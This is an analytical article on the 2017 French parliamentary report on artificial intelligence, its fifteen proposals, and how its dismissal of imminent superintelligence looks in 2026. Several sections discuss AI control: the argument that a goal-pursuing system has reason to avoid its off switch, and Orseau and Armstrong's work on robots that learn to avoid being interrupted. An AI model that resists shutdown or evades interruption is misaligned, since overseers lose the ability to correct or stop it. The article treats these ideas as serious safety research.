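# Dominique Gillot and the 2017 French parliamentary report on artificial intelligence

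## How Gillot and de Ganay came to write the report, 2015–2017

Dominique Gillot, a Socialist senator, and Claude de Ganay, a deputy of the centre-right party Les Républicains, wrote the French parliamentary report on artificial intelligence (AI) *Pour une intelligence artificielle maîtrisée, utile et démystifiée* ("For a controlled, useful and demystified artificial intelligence"). They wrote it for the Office parlementaire d'évaluation des choix scientifiques et technologiques (OPECST), the joint office of the National Assembly and the Senate that studies scientific and technological questions. OPECST adopted the report unanimously on 14 March 2017. It contains fifteen numbered recommendations, called proposals.

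OPECST had never before studied AI directly and as a whole, although it had covered parts of the subject in its work on health, transport and data protection. Gillot and de Ganay wrote that the imminent arrival of superintelligence (AI that exceeds human abilities in all fields) was pure fantasy, but they left open whether it might arrive in the long term.

### The two rapporteurs

Gillot was a rapporteur, a member of Parliament who investigates a subject and writes the report on it. She had joined the Socialist Party in 1974 and the town council of Éragny, north-west of Paris, in 1977, and she taught in a primary school until she became a deputy for Val-d'Oise in 1997, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Dominique Gillot le bilan d'une battante pas toujours comprise*. From July 1999 to February 2001 she was secretary of state for health and social action, a junior ministerial post, under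 Prime Minister Lionel Jospin. She was then mayor of Éragny until 2014. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Dix médecins sortants conservent leur siège* covered the 2011 Senate election, in which she won a seat for Val-d'Oise. She did not stand again when her term ended in 2017.

Nothing in that career concerned computing, and Gillot came to AI through her work on the public understanding of science. On 2 April 2015 she became chair of the Conseil national de la culture scientifique, technique et industrielle (CNCSTI), a council that helps the ministers for culture and research to shape policy on scientific culture. The same year, a conference of French university presidents on the digital university drew her attention to AI. On 9 March 2017, five days before OPECST adopted the report, she presented the council's national strategy to ministers. In that speech, *Discours de Dominique Gillot* (2017),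 she named the demystification of AI among her parliamentary concerns and argued that politicians should base decisions on scientific work, not on the fervour or influence of organised groups. That probably explains much of why the report's title ends with "démystifiée" ("demystified"). She and de Ganay treated fear of AI largely as a failure of public information, and much of what they proposed was teaching.

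De Ganay was an opposition deputy in the National Assembly for the Loiret, a department south of Paris, and Gillot was a senator from the governing left. They recorded one disagreement, over Gillot's suggestion to levy social contributions on robots that replace workers.

### The terms they used

De Ganay and Gillot gave about fifty pages to the history and techniques of AI because they believed nobody could debate it calmly without knowing what it was. They started with the algorithm, a finite and unambiguous sequence of operations or instructions that takes inputs and solves a problem or produces a result. One example is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers, which is more than two thousand years old.

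Ordinary computing applies known algorithms. People tend to reserve the term "artificial intelligence" for problems that still lack a satisfactory algorithm, so its meaning changes as such algorithms are found. Once programs played chess well, people stopped treating chess as evidence that a machine was intelligent.

Programmers use machine learning when there are too many possible inputs to write down the right behaviour for each one. Instead, they write a program that adjusts a model. In supervised learning, the program works through examples with known answers. It compares its output with the right answer, changes the model's parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Unsupervised learning uses examples without known answers. In reinforcement learning, the program acts on an environment, receives a numerical reward, and searches for behaviour that increases the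 reward.

Deep learning is machine learning with artificial neural networks that have many layers. Each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by coefficients called weights and adds up the results. In the simplest design, it gives a positive output if the sum passes a threshold and zero otherwise. A smoother design puts the sum *x* through the function y = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which rises gradually from 0 to 1. Training means finding good weights, usually by backpropagation, in which the program works backwards from the error at the output, layer by layer, to calculate how much to change each weight. Researchers had this method by the 1980s. The rapporteurs attributed its success in the 2010s to much larger data sets and faster processors.

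Gillot and de Ganay considered "neural network" only a metaphor, and an unfortunate one, because like "artificial intelligence" it invites people to imagine a rival to the human mind. They also pointed out that nobody had a theory of why the networks worked so well, and Gillot told her colleagues that the technology was ahead of the science.

Weak AI performs particular tasks. An example is AlphaGo, the program with which Google's company DeepMind beat a champion at the board game Go. Strong AI would have general abilities like a human's. The rapporteurs used "singularity" for the hypothetical moment when AI passes from weak to strong.

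### From the referral to the hearings

Parliament created OPECST by a law of 8 July 1983, and in March 2017 it had thirty-five members from the two chambers. Its task is to anticipate technical questions that may come before legislators. It can study only subjects that others in Parliament refer to it. Rapporteurs then carry out a feasibility study, reviewing existing knowledge and judging whether they can get useful results in the time available. They can recommend dropping the matter, ask for a different question, or go on to a full report.

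AI was already in the news when the referral came. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation near Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had launched an open letter on the potential dangers of AI. It appeared with 700 signatures and had more than 5,000 within a year. De Ganay and Gillot said AI entered public debate with this letter, though they thought it had no serious argument behind it. In July 2015 over a thousand people signed a second letter calling for a ban on weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention.

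The Senate's economic affairs committee asked OPECST for a study of AI on 29 February 2016. Two weeks later, on 15 March, AlphaGo completed a 4–1 win over the Go champion Lee Sedol. The rapporteurs took the result as confirmation that the committee had picked the right subject.

OPECST appointed them on 18 May, and they presented their feasibility study on 28 June. They had looked for a public report, French or European, that described AI technologies and their opportunities and risks, but had found none. The closest documents were a draft report on civil law rules for robotics by Mady Delvaux, a Member of the European Parliament, dated 31 May 2016, and a 2012 proposal for a green paper on robotics law from the association euRobotics. In France, CERNA, a commission on the ethics of digital research, had published on robotics in 2015. The members of OPECST approved a full study.

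The rapporteurs had little time, because interviews began in September 2016 and parliamentary work stopped at the end of February 2017 for the presidential and legislative elections. They described the report as exploratory and asked OPECST to continue studying the subject in 2017 and 2018.

### What they left out

The rapporteurs divided the subject into nine areas and, because they had so little time, kept five as priorities: public research, private research, philosophical and ethical questions, political and legal questions, and education. Research came first because science and technology are OPECST's speciality within Parliament.

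The rapporteurs gave economics, industry and finance second place, since other parliamentary bodies could deal with them at least as well. They thought medicine deserved its own report, so they used medical cases mostly as illustrations. They excluded defence because its regulation was largely an international matter and military secrecy would have made information extremely hard to get. Both reasons are sensible, but the effect was large, because the autonomous weapons discussed in the July 2015 letter fell outside the study. The rapporteurs gave limited treatment to transhumanism, the movement to enhance human beings through technology, because they considered it more an ideology than a science.

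De Ganay and Gillot started from ethics in all five priority areas. They wrote that this focus had the merit of not yielding to the temptation to define a binding legal framework, which might freeze the rules and slow innovation. At the end of their inquiries they were "still not" convinced that legislation was urgent. De Ganay told OPECST that they had approached the work without preconceptions, but they seem to have at least leaned against binding legislation from the start, and the design of the study did little to test that view.

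### Whom they met

The rapporteurs relied on private interviews, five trips and one day of public hearings. They met several times with the French researchers Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, who wrote a book against the idea of the singularity, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who directed AI research at Facebook. They also heard from Serge Abiteboul and Gilles Dowek, who had written a popular book on algorithms, and from the mathematician Stéphane Mallat. Mallat told them that for several years every student on the specialised master's courses at the École normale supérieure had left France after graduating.

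In September 2016 they went to Geneva, to see two brain-simulation projects of the Lausanne polytechnic, and to Arcachon, for a CERNA seminar on the ethics of AI. In Britain, from 13 to 16 December, they visited the House of Commons, the Royal Society and the Alan Turing Institute. They also visited three university centres that study the long-run future of AI or threats to human survival: the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. They met Nick Bostrom, who directed the Oxford institute and wrote *Superintelligence*, and his colleague Stuart Armstrong, who warned that strong AI might come sooner than expected.

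The rapporteurs then spent a week in the United States, from 22 to 29 January 2017. They met officials from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and went to MIT, Harvard, Stanford and Berkeley. At Berkeley they met Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI and was active in the debate about its risks. They also visited Facebook, Google, Apple, Salesforce, the Future of Life Institute and OpenAI, then a foundation little more than a year old. On their last trip, on 8 and 9 February, they visited the European institutions in Brussels and a university laboratory, where they watched a group of simple robots cooperate on tasks that none of them could do alone.

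Gillot and de Ganay reached their verdict on superintelligence after meeting sceptics as well as several of the people who took the danger most seriously.

The public hearings took place at the Senate on 19 January 2017, three days before the American trip and in the month the government launched its AI initiative, France IA. De Ganay and Gillot counted 97,182 people who watched live on Facebook and another 8,600 who watched the recording there, which they called a record audience for the Senate. The parliamentary channel Public Sénat made a special programme from the hearings for the following day.

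### The adoption meeting

The rapporteurs grouped their fifteen proposals under the three adjectives in the report's title. The first five, for a "controlled" AI, concern law, safety, ethics and retraining. The next six, for a "useful" AI, concern research, industry and higher education. The last four, for a "demystified" AI, concern computing lessons in schools and what the public hears about the technology.

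OPECST met on 14 March 2017, chaired by its president, the deputy Jean-Yves Le Déaut. Gillot presented the history, the techniques and the singularity, and de Ganay covered research, the economy, ethics and law. The first vice-president, Senator Bruno Sido, called the work fascinating. He accepted every proposal except the fifth, on retraining workers, to which Gillot had attached her idea about robots. He said OPECST did not handle social or fiscal questions and should send them to the standing committees. Le Déaut also wanted the robot question moved from the proposals to the body of the text. Gillot answered that she was offering a line of thought, not a proposal.

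Sido also doubted the eleventh proposal, on diversity and the place of women in AI research. He said he was not aware of any sexism in science and that the Americans took the best people from all over the world. De Ganay replied that men outnumbered women in scientific courses and in research, and admitted that he did not know how to change this. Gillot gave a separate reason for the proposal, that algorithms could carry biases of sex or origin. Senator Fabienne Keller quoted her former physics teacher, who had said that the number of women in science is the product of a series of factors, each smaller than one. She said that women made up 24% of robotics researchers, and suggested positive discrimination.

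Keller complained that the proposals mostly concerned France, while China was a continent with a vast number of AI researchers. She said all the proposals should be European at the least. Le Déaut agreed and pointed to the Oviedo Convention, an international treaty on biology and medicine whose article 13 bars changes to the genome that descendants would inherit. He asked whether it was time for something similar on AI, perhaps supervised by UNESCO.

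De Ganay answered, correctly, that proposals 1, 2 and 7 already had a European dimension. They concern the level at which to regulate research, a charter for AI and robotics, and European industrial champions. But the other twelve include a national ethics institute, a centre of excellence in France and national research prizes, so Keller and Le Déaut had a point. Gillot said more bluntly that the rapporteurs had found themselves better informed than the European Commission's staff in Brussels. De Ganay confirmed that the people they met there had not even heard of the recent White House and House of Commons reports on AI.

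Senator Delphine Bataille asked how France compared with other countries in public investment and high-performance computing. Gillot spoke about the French school of mathematics and the growing awareness in research bodies, but neither rapporteur gave a figure. Le Déaut then put the report to a vote, with the wording changes they had discussed, and the members adopted it unanimously. OPECST filed it with both chambers the next day.

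## Why the report called imminent superintelligence a fantasy

OPECST (2017) used the phrase "pur fantasme" (pure fantasy) only for the threat from superintelligence in the short and medium term. De Ganay and Gillot called the long-term threat uncertain, and in one heading they allowed that the singularity could be a risk in the long run. They wrote that it makes no sense to deny that strong AI is possible, but they thought it just as unreasonable to announce that it is imminent or to give it a date, because nobody can demonstrate such things scientifically.

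The rapporteurs never said how long the medium term is. They came closest when they remarked that nothing guarantees anyone will be able to build a superintelligence in the coming decades. That is a very weak claim, since one can take a risk seriously without any guarantee that it will happen. In proposal 13, which dealt with what to tell the public, they dropped the time limit and wrote that the arrival of strong AI "remains unlikely". This was a fairly confident claim about the long run, on which they had been agnostic when discussing the science.

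### Nobody can prove a date

The rapporteurs aimed this argument at people who had predicted a date. The writer Vernor Vinge had predicted in 1993 that humans would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Ray Kurzweil, a futurist with a senior research job at Google, expected the singularity in 2045. The rapporteurs responded by citing the record of earlier predictions. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, brothers who spent decades criticising AI research, had pointed out that people had been promising intelligent computers for half a century, and that Alan Turing had expected one by 2000. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, thought it impossible to predict when strong AI would arrive.

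The argument that nobody can say when strong AI will come works well against Kurzweil, but it does not justify the rapporteurs in calling the medium-term threat a fantasy, because it also means that nobody can rule out strong AI within fifteen years. The rapporteurs did have evidence that it was unlikely soon, the best of which came from Yann LeCun, whom Gillot quoted at the adoption meeting. He thought there would be no truly intelligent machines until researchers solved unsupervised learning, which might take years or decades. He added that, in truth, "we know nothing about it".

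The rapporteurs also included some evidence pointing the other way. Right after Stuart Armstrong's warning that strong AI might come early, they described two results from Google. In an October 2016 study, neural networks trained to keep their messages secret learned to encrypt them without being taught an encryption algorithm. Other researchers concluded that Google's translation system had developed an internal language. Neither result shows that strong AI was near, but the rapporteurs did not say why Armstrong was wrong.

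The report also did not answer the mathematician I. J. Good, whom it quoted in a footnote. In 1965 Good asked readers to imagine a machine that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Each round might not bring a large enough improvement to keep the process going. But Good's argument explains why strong AI might quickly turn into superintelligence, and the complaint about dates does not apply to it because it doesn't name one.

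### Whether a machine could understand

Much of the rapporteurs' case concerns the mind. They wrote that the fantasies were largely about algorithms becoming conscious, and that the prophets of catastrophe forget that human intelligence involves emotions and a body and cannot be reduced to calculation. They were arguing against computationalism, the theory that the mind is an information-processing system and that thinking consists of applying rules.

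They were especially taken with the Chinese room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a closed room with a catalogue of rules. A Chinese speaker outside passes in written questions, and the person uses the rules to choose which symbols to pass back. The symbols form good answers, so the Chinese speaker believes the person inside speaks Chinese, but that person has understood nothing. Searle concluded that a computer, which also only follows rules, can simulate understanding without having any.

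Philosophers still argue about whether Searle was right, but this hardly matters to the question of danger, because he stipulated that the room's answers are good. If someone asked how to make a poison, the room would produce working recipes whether or not anyone in it understood them. The Chinese room therefore does not show any limit on what a machine can do.

The rapporteurs seem to have missed this because "strong AI" has two meanings. Searle used it for the thesis that a suitably programmed computer would literally have a mind. In discussions of the singularity, it means a machine with general abilities like a human's. De Ganay and Gillot wrote that the Chinese room is meant to show that AI can only ever be weak, and said they were sympathetic to this view. Two pages earlier, they had written that denying the possibility of strong AI makes no sense. These statements are consistent if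 the first is about minds and the second about abilities, but the rapporteurs did not make that distinction.

The sociologist Dominique Cardon made a related point to the rapporteurs. He thought the idea of strong AI tempts people because they project human ways of reasoning onto future machines. That is a fair criticism of *Terminator*, and probably of much journalism. It is less fair to Armstrong and his colleagues, since a program that very competently pursues a badly chosen goal can do damage without hatred or ambition. The rapporteurs also judged machines by a rather human standard. They quoted the roboticist Raja Chatila, who said that to be intelligent like a human, a machine must first perceive itself and feel its surroundings. That may be true, but a machine might outdo people at chemistry or at breaking into computers without having humanlike intelligence.

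### AlphaGo and the cat

The best argument against imminent superintelligence was how limited existing machines were. Gillot told her colleagues that AlphaGo was perhaps the best Go player of all time, yet it could not talk or tell a cat from a dog, which any human beginner at Go can do. The computer scientist Laurence Devillers said it was misleading to speak of a machine beating a man when a hundred engineers were behind the machine. Chatila added that robots could not form general knowledge of their surroundings and could make decisions only about fairly simple problems that people had modelled well in advance.

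All of this was true in 2017 and was a good reason to think that superintelligence was not imminent, but it did not show how long the gap would last. The rapporteurs should have been wary of relying on it, because they had noted that some people thought a victory at Go was impossible until AlphaGo won.

The rapporteurs ended more cheerfully, with the idea that AI would extend human intelligence rather than compete with it. François Taddéi, who directed an interdisciplinary research centre in Paris, told them that in chess a human working with a machine could beat both the best human and the best machine. They generalised this into a rule that such "centaurs" are always stronger than any machine. But a human partner helps only while they can still see something the machine misses. In chess that advantage was already small, and it may not last there or anywhere else.

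Several of the people who reassured the rapporteurs worked for companies building AI. LeCun, of Facebook, asked why anyone should believe in a moment of rupture when machines would simply amplify human intelligence. Greg Corrado of Google and Rob High of IBM both preferred to talk about tools that augment human abilities. These men knew the technology and may well have been sincere, but they also had an obvious interest in the public agreeing with them, which the rapporteurs did not mention.

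### The open letter and the smokescreen

They were much more suspicious of people who warned about AI. OPECST said the open letter of January 2015 gave no serious argument for the supposed risk of AI turning malicious. In the English summary of *Toward a Controlled, Useful and Demystified Artificial Intelligence*, de Ganay and Gillot (2017) also wrote that the letter had "no scientific basis".

The letter, "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence", is only a few paragraphs long. Its central sentence, which the rapporteurs quoted elsewhere, is that it is important to study how society can reap the benefits of AI and avoid the pitfalls. The letter contains no argument or prediction that AI will turn malicious.

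The rapporteurs' charge against the letter is true at most of the covering page, because the arguments are in the accompanying research-priorities document by Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark. The document distinguishes between verification (did the engineers build the system right?), validity (did they build the right system?), security against attack, and control (can people still correct the system once it is running?). Control is a concern because a system that chooses whatever actions best complete its task has a reason to avoid anything that would stop it, including an off switch. This is a serious argument, even if one thinks engineers will find the problem easy to fix. The rapporteurs, who had met Russell at Berkeley, took the same worry seriously enough to recommend a "red button".

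The rapporteurs did not know this field very well. They wrote that Russell led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and that it was founded at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016. That institute dates from 2000 and has never been part of the university. Russell's centre is the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which did open in 2016.

The rapporteurs also wondered about the motives behind industry initiatives on AI. Elon Musk had co-founded OpenAI and helped to fund conferences on the dangers of AI, and Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon, Microsoft and IBM had joined the Partnership on AI, a body for discussing the ethics of the technology. De Ganay asked his colleagues whether these "new giants" might want to clear their names or distract from real short-term problems, such as their use of personal data. He and Gillot had not made up their minds and gave the founders the benefit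 of the doubt, but they concluded that the initiatives put too much emphasis on the danger of a strong AI that could dominate humanity or drive it extinct.

It was reasonable to ask this about companies that make their money from data, but the evidence in the report mostly counts against it. The Partnership on AI listed privacy and fairness among its subjects. The Future of Life Institute was supporting 37 research projects, including work on AI that can explain its decisions, which the rapporteurs also wanted. In January 2017 the institute had also held a conference at Asilomar in California, where the participants agreed on 23 principles, two of them about personal data and privacy. The rapporteurs reprinted another principle, which was to avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI while experts disagree, but they did not follow it.

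### A call for a ban

The most radical opponents of AI research in France were the Association française contre l'intelligence artificielle (AFCIA), which filed its statutes in July 2015. AFCIA considered research towards AI beyond human level illegitimate and dangerous. It lobbied public authorities for a worldwide legal ban on AI research, which it believed was the only way to spare humanity a disastrous future. The rapporteurs met its president, Cédric Sauviat, and found his case well constructed but his analyses excessive or even unfounded. They treated the association as a symptom of French anxiety, since apparently no other country had a similar one. The economist Jacques Attali had surprised de Ganay in late 2016 by calling for a moratorium on AI.

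AFCIA did ask for more than its premises supported. If the danger lies in AI beyond human level, that is no reason to forbid research on translation or medical imaging. The rapporteurs could have made this objection, but they didn't, and they never identified which of Sauviat's analyses was unfounded. Instead, they used a footnote to point readers to the pictures from *Metropolis* and *The Matrix* on the association's website.

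The narrower version of the demand has since found far more support. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists can make it safe and the public accepts it. In a legal commentary, DDG objected that the statement does not specify who would decide whether those conditions are met. This is a real problem, and people can discuss it without deciding whether anyone is irrational.

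### Telling the public

The rapporteurs thought unfounded fear was holding AI back and wanted the state to help dispel it. According to figures the government quoted in January 2017, 65% of French people worried about the development of AI, compared with 36% of Britons and 22% of Americans. The philosopher Bernard Stiegler found the French result rather reassuring, as a sign that people saw both the promise and the danger. De Ganay and Gillot disagreed, replying that nothing showed that AI's drawbacks outweighed its advantages.

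Proposal 13 is for communication campaigns, an international fair for AI and robotics in France, and educational television. The rapporteurs wanted the fair because Europe had no equivalent of the Consumer Electronics Show in Las Vegas. One programme they recommended as a model was *La Faute à l'algo*, a series of six-minute episodes on the channel Nolife. The series is set in 2098, after algorithms have taken control of society, but it explains algorithms well enough.

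Under proposal 14, the state would teach people about the practical consequences of AI and robots so that they could view the coming changes positively. De Ganay wanted something more ambitious than retraining: a debate about what kind of society people wanted. In proposal 15, the rapporteurs called for vigilance about "spectacular and alarmist" uses of the idea of AI, within the limits of free expression. They suggested working with the advertising industry's self-regulatory body to check advertisements, and creating a non-binding charter to stop companies from using "AI" merely as a sales word. De Ganay also suggested raising awareness in journalism schools so that future reporters would present AI in a balanced way.

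The advertising checks were a good idea and would have restrained exaggerated hopes as well as fears. The campaigns are harder to defend. In proposal 4, the rapporteurs asked for a national institute to lead a public debate on the ethics of AI, and they said repeatedly that the debate should be calm and open. But they had already decided that the campaigns would teach the public that AI is above all beneficial, that strong AI is unlikely, and that AI complements human beings and does not compete with them. That last claim is hard to reconcile with proposal 5, on retraining workers whose jobs AI will change, and harder still with Gillot's idea of levying contributions on robots that replace workers. The rapporteurs also wanted technology companies to share the cost of the campaigns, including companies they suspected of misleading the public.

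In the rapporteurs' defence, people cannot debate AI sensibly without knowing roughly how it works, and the rapporteurs said that their proposals should be discussed again as the science advanced. In a poll for the French data protection authority, people who knew more about algorithms trusted them more. That may be because explanation reassures people, or because people who like computers learn more about them. In the same poll, 64% of respondents saw algorithms as more of a threat than an opportunity because of the personal data they accumulate. The rapporteurs shared this fear, which does not come from films.

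Telling people that strong AI is unlikely means making a forecast, which explaining backpropagation to them does not. The rapporteurs had said that nobody could make such a forecast scientifically. At the adoption meeting, Gillot went further than the written text and said that "ignorant people" were spreading the catastrophic visions. It is hard to see how someone with Armstrong's views could have joined a debate on those terms.

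French opinion has stayed wary of AI. A survey by the pollster OpinionWay for the AI-safety group CeSIA found that only 8% of French people wanted faster development of AI in France and Europe (CeSIA, *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l'IA*). CeSIA campaigns for more regulation, and people may want caution for many reasons besides superintelligence.

### The verdict in 2026

OPECST returned to the question several times. In a report with minutes from December 2023, OPECST (2023) included a chapter on whether AI is a threat and classed the question as a controversy. A year later, Sabatou, Chaize and Narassiguin (2024) wrote a full report on generative AI, *Les nouveaux développements de l’intelligence artificielle*. In its summary of that report, OPECST still wrote of "irrational anxieties" alongside excessive expectations, in nearly the same words as the 2017 report.

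The experts OPECST consulted no longer agreed even roughly on how quickly AI would advance. At the office's hearing *Où va l’IA* on 2 April 2026, the deputy Alexandre Sabatou recalled what two of them had told him for the 2024 report. LeCun expected progress to slow sharply, as when someone digging a hole hits granite. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, thought that general AI could arrive very quickly. The office's president, Stéphane Piednoir, said that some changes were coming faster than its members had imagined.

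The AlphaGo argument has held up least well. In 2017, shortly after the rapporteurs finished, researchers introduced the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models. These models learn mostly from unlabelled data, so they have at least partly overcome the obstacle LeCun named. Patrick Pérez, head of the French laboratory Kyutai, told OPECST that in some fields the models had gone from primary-school to university level in about a year, and that they now handled images and sound as well as text.

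Pérez added that the models had taken part in the Mathematical Olympiads, could assist with advanced research in mathematics and other sciences, and had upended software development within a year. A single model can now talk, tell a cat from a dog and help a mathematician, the breadth that Gillot found missing in AlphaGo. Robots are further behind. Jean Ponce, a computer scientist at the École normale supérieure, told the OPECST hearing that it is not enough for a robot to be 90% sure whether it is looking at a cow or a hen, because a mistake may break the robot or hurt somebody.

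Pérez also described AI systems that help train other AI systems by producing and labelling data, and noted that AI researchers were among the people using coding agents. This is a modest form of the loop that Good imagined in 1965. Good's argument therefore deserved more than a footnote, although these examples do not show that the loop will accelerate out of control.

Chatila, who had helped to persuade the rapporteurs in 2017, now sits on OPECST's scientific council. He told the OPECST hearing that reasoning models produce only a kind of illusion of reasoning, and he also asked whether humans would always be able to control AI. Jean-Frédéric Gerbeau, of the national computing institute Inria, also listed loss of control among the questions about AI agents. Chatila's two remarks are consistent, because people can lose control of a machine that understands nothing. The rapporteurs had missed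 this distinction between whether a machine understands and whether people can control it.

Superintelligence has not arrived, so de Ganay and Gillot were right about the short term. They never said how long the medium term was, so whether they were right about it depends on what they meant. It would end in March 2027 if they meant ten years, or in 2037 if they meant twenty. Calling the threat a fantasy for twenty years means relying on the slowdown that LeCun expected and dismissing Bengio's view that general AI could come very quickly.

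## Safety, ethics and law: the proposals and what followed

De Ganay and Gillot devoted their first five proposals to dangers that existed in 2017 or seemed close, such as a robot that nobody can stop, a program that discriminates, or an accident for which nobody pays. Much of what they asked for is now in European law, but that is no evidence of their influence, because the European Parliament and the engineers' association IEEE were recommending many of the same things at the time.

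### Rules for research and rules for products

In proposal 1, OPECST advised against overly strong legal constraints on AI research and preferred European or international rules to national ones. The rapporteurs feared that strict rules would raise the cost of compliance and of bringing products to market, and that France would lose the advantage its researchers gave it. They also opposed wide use of the precautionary principle, under which authorities may restrict an activity before anyone has proved it harmful. They thought restricting research in advance went against the scientific spirit.

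These reasons don't quite fit the proposal, which is about research, because the costs of compliance and marketing fall mostly on companies that sell things. A country can require tests before a product goes on sale without restricting research. In a footnote, the rapporteurs suggested that autonomous AI systems might one day need a compulsory period of tests and observation before mass sale, as medicines do. They left this out of the fifteen proposals, although it would have been more burdensome than any of them.

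The report also relied on Rodolphe Gélin and Olivier Guilhem, the scientific and legal directors of SoftBank Robotics, who said there was no major gap in the law. As employees of a robot maker they were hardly neutral, but they had a point. France's highest civil and criminal court, the Cour de cassation, had already found employers responsible in cases involving industrial robots in 2003, including one in which a worker died in a packaging factory.

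The European Union eventually regulated AI, though not lightly. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the European Commission proposed an AI regulation in 2021 and the final Act appeared in July 2024. It sorts AI systems by risk and places the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that help choose job applicants. Systems developed solely for scientific research are exempt, so on a narrow reading the rapporteurs got the European rules and the freedom for research that they wanted.

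They might still have disliked the result. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argued that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. The EU amended it in 2026, but Raposo thought the changes were more cosmetic than real and said they only gave the EU more time. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026 (National Law Review), six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to start. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products that already have to meet European safety rules.

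### The red button

Proposal 2 is for safe, transparent and fair algorithms and robots. For safety, the rapporteurs wanted physical or virtual "red buttons" that would let people switch a system off. They credited the idea to Google, citing a June 2016 article in *Le Monde*. The article was based on *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), by Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford. The rapporteurs had set aside Armstrong's warning about strong AI.

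Orseau and Armstrong asked what happens when people repeatedly interrupt a program that learns from rewards. Suppose a robot gets a larger reward for fetching boxes from outside a warehouse than for sorting boxes inside. Whenever it rains, somebody switches the robot off and carries it in, and it loses the reward. Without anyone intending it, the robot may then learn to stay inside even on dry days. It would do so because the interruptions lower its average reward for going outside, not because it fears being switched off.

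Whether this happens depends on how the robot learns. Let Q(s, a) be its estimate of the total future reward from taking action *a* in situation *s*. Suppose it takes the action, receives a reward *r* and arrives in a new situation *s′*. A method called Sarsa then moves the estimate towards r + γQ(s′, a′), where *a′* is the action the robot takes next and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If a person forces the robot to stop at *s′*, the forced stop lowers the estimate, and the robot learns to avoid reaching *s′*. Another method, Q-learning, moves the estimate towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), which uses the value of the best action available at *s′*, whether or not the robot was allowed to take it, so the interruption doesn't lower the estimate. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safe in this sense and that a small change makes Sarsa safe too.

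This solves a fairly narrow problem. It covers programs that learn from past interruptions, but not ones that plan ahead and have a reason to avoid the off switch. De Ganay and Gillot said only that more research was necessary. They also mentioned a study by Thierry Berthier, Jean-Gabriel Ganascia and Olivier Kempf of how AI systems might cause a military crisis. In its scenario, the AI doesn't intend harm or understand what it is doing, and the danger comes from a series of human choices and automatic mechanisms that are each harmless on their own. The rapporteurs could have used this scenario when they discussed superintelligence.

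They pointed out in a footnote that using a red button to stop a system suddenly can have serious and unpredictable consequences, so an operator may have to choose quickly between the harm from a malfunctioning system and the harm from stopping it. A robot holding a patient in the air, for example, should not simply go limp. CERNA, the digital-research ethics commission, had asked the harder question of whether a robot may ever, or must sometimes, prevent its user from switching it off.

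Raja Chatila told the rapporteurs that the red button "is fine, but it is already too late". He wanted people to monitor systems constantly and catch deviations before they caused trouble, especially where AI controls something like a large city's electricity supply. He was right that a button is useless if nobody notices in time that they should press it, but monitoring doesn't replace the button, since whoever spots a deviation still needs a way to act.

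At the adoption meeting, Le Déaut said that every machine that comes out of AI should stay under human control. Gillot answered that this was the red button and agreed to repeat the point in the report's conclusion. The published conclusion does not mention it.

The AI Act now contains a version of both ideas. The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to monitor it and to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. The safe-state requirement partly addresses the rapporteurs' worry about sudden stops. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) notes that the 2026 amendment left the human-oversight duties unchanged. But they apply only from the new dates, so a care robot that counts as a medical device may not have to meet them until August 2028.

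### Logs, bias and explanations

The rapporteurs also wanted AI systems to keep event logs, like aircraft flight recorders, so that investigators could trace a malfunction to the last decisions and the reasons for them. The AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically, from the same dates as the oversight duties.

A log is less useful for a neural network than for an aircraft, because it can record the network's inputs and outputs without explaining why the network produced those outputs. The rapporteurs knew this and made explicability, the ability to say why an algorithm produced a given result, a research priority. They praised TransAlgo, a project on algorithmic transparency that the computing institute Inria had started in January 2017, but wanted several teams to work on the problem in parallel. They also admitted that their demands for safe, transparent and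 fair machines might be impossible to meet.

The rapporteurs recommended choosing transparent methods over opaque ones when both perform equally well. Their example was Bayesian networks, which calculate with explicit probabilities that people can inspect. This rule is sensible but has little force, because people mostly choose deep learning when it performs better. The rapporteurs did not discuss the difficult question of how much accuracy to give up for an explanation, for example in deciding who gets a loan.

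Since October 2016, French law has required public authorities to tell people when they use an algorithm to reach a decision about them, and to give them the main rules if they ask. A month later, Senator Sylvie Robert questioned the government about Admission post-bac, the website that allocated places in higher education. She cited a study of the Toulouse area, which found that students from better-off families entered the most selective courses far more often than others with equivalent school records. The junior minister, Clotilde Valter, replied that the site only recorded students' wishes, and could not answer Robert's more precise questions.

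If Valter was right, this illustrates the rapporteurs' view that bias comes from data more than from algorithms. Even a neutral algorithm would reproduce the inequality in the wishes it received. But the rapporteurs slightly overstated their point, because designers make choices too. Some courses allocated places by drawing lots, and correcting the data would not have changed that.

Finding bias may require personal data that privacy law protects. For example, it is hard to check whether a program treats people differently based on their ethnic origin without knowing what it is. The 2026 amendment widened the legal basis for processing data to detect some biases, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

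### The charter and the ethics institute

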